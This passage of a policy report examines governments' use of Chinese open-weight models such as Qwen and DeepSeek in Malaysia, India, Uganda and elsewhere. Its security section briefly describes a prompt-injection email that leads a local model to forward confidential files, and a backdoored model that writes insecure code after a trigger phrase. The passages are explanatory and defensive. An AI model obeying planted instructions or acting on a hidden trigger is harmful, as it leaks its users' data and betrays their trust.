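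Colville later tested NurAI, a chatbot that the Malaysian company Zetrix developed with DeepSeek and markets as the first AI aligned with Islamic law. The Wire China reports that although NurAI is meant for Muslim users and was developed with advice from Islamic scholars in three countries, its answers on the treatment of Muslim Uyghurs in Xinjiang matched the Chinese government's justifications. On the rights of LGBTQ people in Malaysia, it gave a religious answer that told them to "draw closer to Allah". Its makers had apparently shaped its answers on religion and sexuality, but either hadn't addressed those on Xinjiang or had chosen to keep them. A deliberate choice is quite possible, since Zetrix is the Guangxi government's partner in the joint AI centre in Malaysia.

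These are small tests by one journalist, and neither includes an American model with the same local training. Sunbird's two newest models, one built on Qwen and the other on Gemma, would make a better comparison. Someone could ask both the same fifty questions in Luganda and have Ugandan readers grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If only the Qwen version favoured Beijing, the base model would be the likely cause, but if both did, Sunbird's own data would be the first thing to check.

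Developers who hold a model's weights can correct a slant, but they have to notice it first, and a team that mainly tests translation may never ask about Xinjiang. How much the slant matters depends on the use. A farmer who asks Sunflower about rain is unlikely to encounter Beijing's view of democracy, but a pupil who uses it for history homework might. Some people in Southeast Asia told The Wire China that American AI is just as bad. That doesn't make the answers on Xinjiang more accurate, but it could be a reason to test American models too.

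### Security on local machines

Running a model on machines cut off from outside networks keeps data from the model's developer but doesn't fix weaknesses in the model. If a ministry uses a local model to sort email, an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. A model vulnerable to this attack may follow the instructions wherever it runs. The ministry can limit the damage by not letting the model send anything, which works equally well for Qwen and Gemma.

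AI Singapore's warnings give no reason to assume that an American base model is safer after adaptation. AI Singapore says in its notes for the Qwen-based SEA-LION version 4.5 that it has not aligned the model for safety or tested it against adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model misbehave. It gives the same warning about safety alignment for *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B*, which is built on an American model. AI Singapore leaves safety training to users, and a small company that downloads SEA-LION for a customer service bot may not have anyone who can do it.

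Western critics also allege that Beijing could exploit security flaws in Chinese models. A maker could in principle train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, and then to write insecure code or give false answers. Users would find it very hard to detect such behaviour by inspecting billions of parameters. Alibaba does not publish the training data that might reveal it, and neither does Google for Gemma. Ordinary testing can lower the risk of accidental flaws, but it is much less likely to find a deliberately hidden trigger.

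A local copy also doesn't update automatically. If researchers find a weakness in Qwen3-32B, Alibaba can fix the version on its own servers, but a ministry running a local copy has to wait for Alibaba to publish corrected weights, then install them and repeat any local training.

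## What governments have decided

### Malaysia

For about a day in May 2025, Malaysia seemed to have adopted a Chinese model as a national one. Deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching launched a new AI system on 19 May. According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*, she said that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, was running it on eight of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The system hosted a DeepSeek model, which she called the first sovereign language model to operate at national scale in Malaysia. Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025) cites prepared remarks in which she promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026.

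The next day her office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had just cited the launch as proof that a complete set of Chinese AI technology had arrived in Malaysia. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had declared that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American export controls, a statement it later softened to a warning about risks (Fortune, 2025). American pressure is the obvious explanation, though Malaysia has not confirmed it.

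Two days after the launch, the trade ministry said the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, but a month earlier it had agreed with Skyvast, a private company, to promote a "sovereign" cloud that would use them. Most likely, a deputy minister presented a private company's small pilot, with eight chips that would fit in a single server, as national policy.

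Her office's withdrawal covered the chips but not DeepSeek. In August 2025 the trade ministry said that the private sector's use of AI was not subject to government control, according to Kamil (2025), in *MITI*. That month the deputy prime minister launched NurAI, the DeepSeek-based chatbot for Muslims, which its maker hopes to sell to government agencies. The launch was not a government purchase, but Malaysia's leaders were evidently willing to be publicly associated with a Chinese model.

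Malaysia's public spending and official partnerships favour American companies. According to The Wire China, the country's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main companies building AI infrastructure and training programmes, and mentions no Chinese company. The digital ministry is also giving government workers more of Google's AI products. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, thinks an official agreement with Alibaba or Huawei would attract unwelcome American attention. The budget may therefore understate how much Chinese technology Malaysians use.

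Malaysia's best-known home-made model, Ilmu, was built by YTL, a private conglomerate that partnered with Nvidia in 2023. The head of YTL's AI unit says the company trained Ilmu on the largest cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips outside America. Access to American chips matters more to YTL than access to any Chinese model, because it needs chips to train a model but could do so without Alibaba's Qwen.

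The joint AI centre with Guangxi had much clearer government backing than Teo's project. In April 2025 MYEG, the company behind the Zetrix blockchain, agreed to set it up with a firm owned by the Guangxi government. Malaysia's trade minister witnessed the exchange of agreements, according to Bernama's *MYEG Partners Beitou IT Innovation to Set Up Flagship China-ASEAN AI Lab* (2025). His ministry disowned the Huawei project the following month.

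The 10 billion yuan mentioned earlier was probably not meant for this centre alone, although The Wire China describes it as an investment in the centre. When the partners signed, TechNode Global reported that Guangxi had allocated the sum through an investment fund for such projects under a wider programme with Southeast Asia. Zetrix's *MYEG and Beitou IT Innovation to Establish Flagship China-ASEAN AI Lab* uses the same wording. In September 2025 Guangxi launched a fund of that size, which is probably the same money. According to People's Daily Online's *S China's Guangxi launches AI investment fund* (2025), the fund's targets include AI chips, satellite sensing and low-altitude aircraft, and only 20 percent will go directly into companies, so the centre's own budget could be a small fraction of the total.

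The centre is not mainly about language models either. Its first planned service was the mutual recognition of digital identity documents between Malaysia and Guangxi. When the centre opened on 5 June 2026, its exhibits included crop-protection drones, robotic fish and a durian-harvesting system, according to Seetao's *The China Malaysia Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Center has been launched* (2026).

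### India

In January 2025 India's finance ministry advised its staff not to use AI tools, including both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office computers and devices because they could expose confidential documents. The advice did not rule out running a model on the government's own machines. In November 2026 S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the IT ministry, said that the government uses open-weight models internally because this keeps data in the country (webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026)). He didn't name the models, so his statement is not evidence that ministries run Qwen.

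Both positions depend on where the data goes rather than on who made the model. They also fit Indian policy of the past three decades, in which governments have favoured open source to cut costs and preserve sovereignty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

The Indian government is funding domestic models through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of 103.72 billion rupees that it approved in March 2024. Under the programme, 12 start-ups are developing 20 models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis of the programme's computing subsidies up to October 2026. Builders of foundation models received 10.58 billion of the 12.75 billion rupees committed, or 83 percent, while researchers and students received 0.8 percent. Kotasthane and colleagues instead want India to stay open to models from several countries and to build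 its strength in applications, data and fine-tuning. Sunbird's results in Uganda partly support their view, since a small team with good local data greatly improved a free model.

The American order of June 2026 strengthened the case for domestic models. On 25 June, while the order was in force, Krishnan said India had sought American assurances against abrupt cutoffs (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). Access to Claude Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic announced the order, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026).

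Washington kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, the model India wanted for finding weaknesses in critical software. Krishnan said the IT ministry was using other models for this work and put them at 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos. Indian companies meanwhile began evaluating Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Experts Gupta consulted expect firms that switch to these models to be slow to return, because they would have to retest, retrain and recertify their systems.

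By November officials were considering a stricter policy. *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 2026) reports officials saying that they might ask critical departments at national and state level, particularly in defence and aerospace, to avoid foreign companies' frontier models and agents completely. One official said that some Indian models had up to 80 percent of the capacity of the leading ones, but that figure means little without a named test. The plan is not yet a rule, and it is unclear whether it would cover a copy of a Chinese model that Indians run on a closed network.

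### The dispute over Sarvam

Sarvam, a start-up in Bangalore, is the most prominent company in the IndiaAI Mission. It used subsidised chips to train a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch, and the government is supporting its work towards a trillion-parameter model. On 17 November 2026 its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The same week, the company launched Token Factory, an API that sells access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai alongside Sarvam's own.

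Critics saw a contradiction, but Sarvam's founders told Bloomberg that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the service and that customers' data would stay in India (Business Standard, *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform*, 2026). A week later Krishnan said the government saw no misuse of its support. He argued that AI companies need revenue and said several other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar offerings.

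His argument is reasonable, but the revenue may be modest. Sarvam says it already processes over 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. Its price list, Sarvam's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, gives introductory rates per million tokens of 14 rupees for new input, 0.25 rupees for input stored from earlier requests, and 55 rupees for output. If 30 percent of the tokens were new input, 60 percent stored input and 10 percent output, Sarvam would take in about 4.4 million rupees a day, or 1.6 billion a year, before paying for chips and electricity. That is 15 percent of what the government has committed to model builders in computing subsidies. It would help keep a company going but would not replace state support for training very large models.

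Sarvam's customers depend on Sarvam, which can raise its prices or drop a model. But they don't send their data to China, and if Sarvam failed, another Indian company could host the same weights. However, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so an Indian host that grew large enough could need a Chinese company's consent.

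### State projects elsewhere

Some governments have hardly begun to choose. Indonesia has asked a non-governmental organisation, Korika, to draft the framework for its national AI strategy, and has repeatedly delayed a central roadmap for AI development, according to The Wire China. It also has little money to spend on AI. The national research agency, which oversees plans for an AI supercomputer, has an annual budget of about 12 trillion rupiah, as much as the president's free school meals programme could cost every ten days.

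Two public projects in other regions adapted an American model, Meta's Llama. Chile's national AI centre led Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, and Nigeria's government backed N-ATLaS, a model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. Neither choice is strong evidence of attitudes to China, because Llama was the usual starting point when work on both began.

Chinese companies have offered African governments and businesses more than models. Sharma reports that Huawei launched a cloud region in Egypt and an Arabic language model, and has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. These investments don't show that Egyptian ministries use the model. African sovereign AI projects still rely heavily on American cloud services and grants, according to Sharma. A state could therefore adopt a Chinese model and still pay an American company to run it.

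### Restrictions and American pressure

The measures below differ a good deal in force, and two of the four came from Washington.

| Date | Who acted | Legal force | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | India's finance ministry | Advice to its own staff | AI apps, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices |
| May 2025 | US Commerce Department | Guidance on export rules, later softened to a warning | Huawei's Ascend chips |
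| June 2026 | US government | Order to Anthropic | Foreigners' access to two closed models |
| November 2026 | Unnamed Indian officials | A plan | Foreign frontier models in critical government departments |

None of these measures bans Chinese weights for the public or private companies. India's plan comes closest, but it would bind only government departments. A general ban would be hard to enforce, since anyone can copy the files. Sharma writes that even in the United States, every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

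The American government may still go further. In September Sharma described reports that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The treasury secretary had also said sanctions were possible. The order on hosting would not cover an Indian host, but sanctions on Moonshot could be harder to ignore for a start-up with American investors, such as Sarvam.

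Membership of the American-led Pax Silica coalition has not stopped India or Singapore from using Chinese models. Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION uses Qwen, and India's IT ministry has defended a company that sells access to DeepSeek. Kotasthane (2026) argues in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last* that India sides with the West on chips and minerals but keeps its options open on models. It can do this because a downloaded model doesn't require Chinese hardware.

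India's membership in Pax Silica didn't protect it from the June order either. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer whom Gupta quotes, wants India to seek a transparent system of access for trusted partners, based on Pax Silica, instead of relying on case-by-case decisions. Until such a system exists, India can cite its membership when it asks for American models, but it has no guarantee of getting them.

### The argument over dependence

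A Hindustan Times opinion piece, *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), argues that running a Chinese model on Indian machines can leave India less dependent than using an American API. Washington could cut off an Indian bank that relies on Claude, whereas Alibaba could neither cut off a bank that runs its own copy of Qwen nor see its data. The piece compares the Chinese lab to a textbook author, who is not involved when someone reads the book in another country.

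The comparison works for access and data, but less well for content. The piece also describes an experiment in which Chinese models gave largely neutral answers when non-Chinese companies hosted them and censored answers when Chinese companies did. But Colville's results with Sunflower show that some of Beijing's official positions can remain in the weights.

Sharma replies that countries depend on the next release rather than on the one they already have. She compares this with Ethiopia's telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national phone network, without requiring the country to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Sharma expects Chinese models to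 create a similar dependence as engineers, tools and fine-tuned versions accumulate around them.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Hindustan Times piece predicts that Beijing will curtail access to the leading models, possibly within 18 months, and argues that India should therefore build computing capacity now. Sharma accepts that the dependence is shallow today, because a ministry can still retrain on an American model next quarter. How much losing access to newer models would matter depends largely on how quickly a given task outgrows an old one. A tax office could use the same version of Qwen to sort letters for years, but a team that defends government networks can't keep an old model that long, since attackers will have newer ones. India's efforts to get Mythos 5 show how much even a temporary gap can matter in network defense.

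Kotasthane and colleagues propose estimating Beijing's leverage by asking how long other countries' labs would take to match the models that China withheld. If the labs needed a few months, users would switch to other models and Alibaba would lose cloud customers. If they needed 12 to 18 months, Beijing could bargain with the governments that had built on Chinese models. Kotasthane and colleagues judge that users are not yet locked in, because switching is still cheap enough. Sunbird's use of both Qwen and Gemma supports this, at least for small projects. A bank would pay more to rewrite software and repeat its security checks.

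Running open-weight models still requires chips. The Hindustan Times piece concedes that American firms design every AI chip that runs models in India, and that Washington could restrict them. Using Qwen can therefore reduce India's exposure to American decisions about models, but India remains fully exposed to decisions about chips. Huawei's chips would be the obvious alternative, but Malaysia's experience in May 2025 suggests that a government might face repercussions for choosing them openly.

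China wants its models to draw users towards its chips. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. But moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. Governments can also keep a second supplier much more cheaply than Ethiopia could, because trying Gemma alongside Qwen requires a download and some testing rather than a second phone network.
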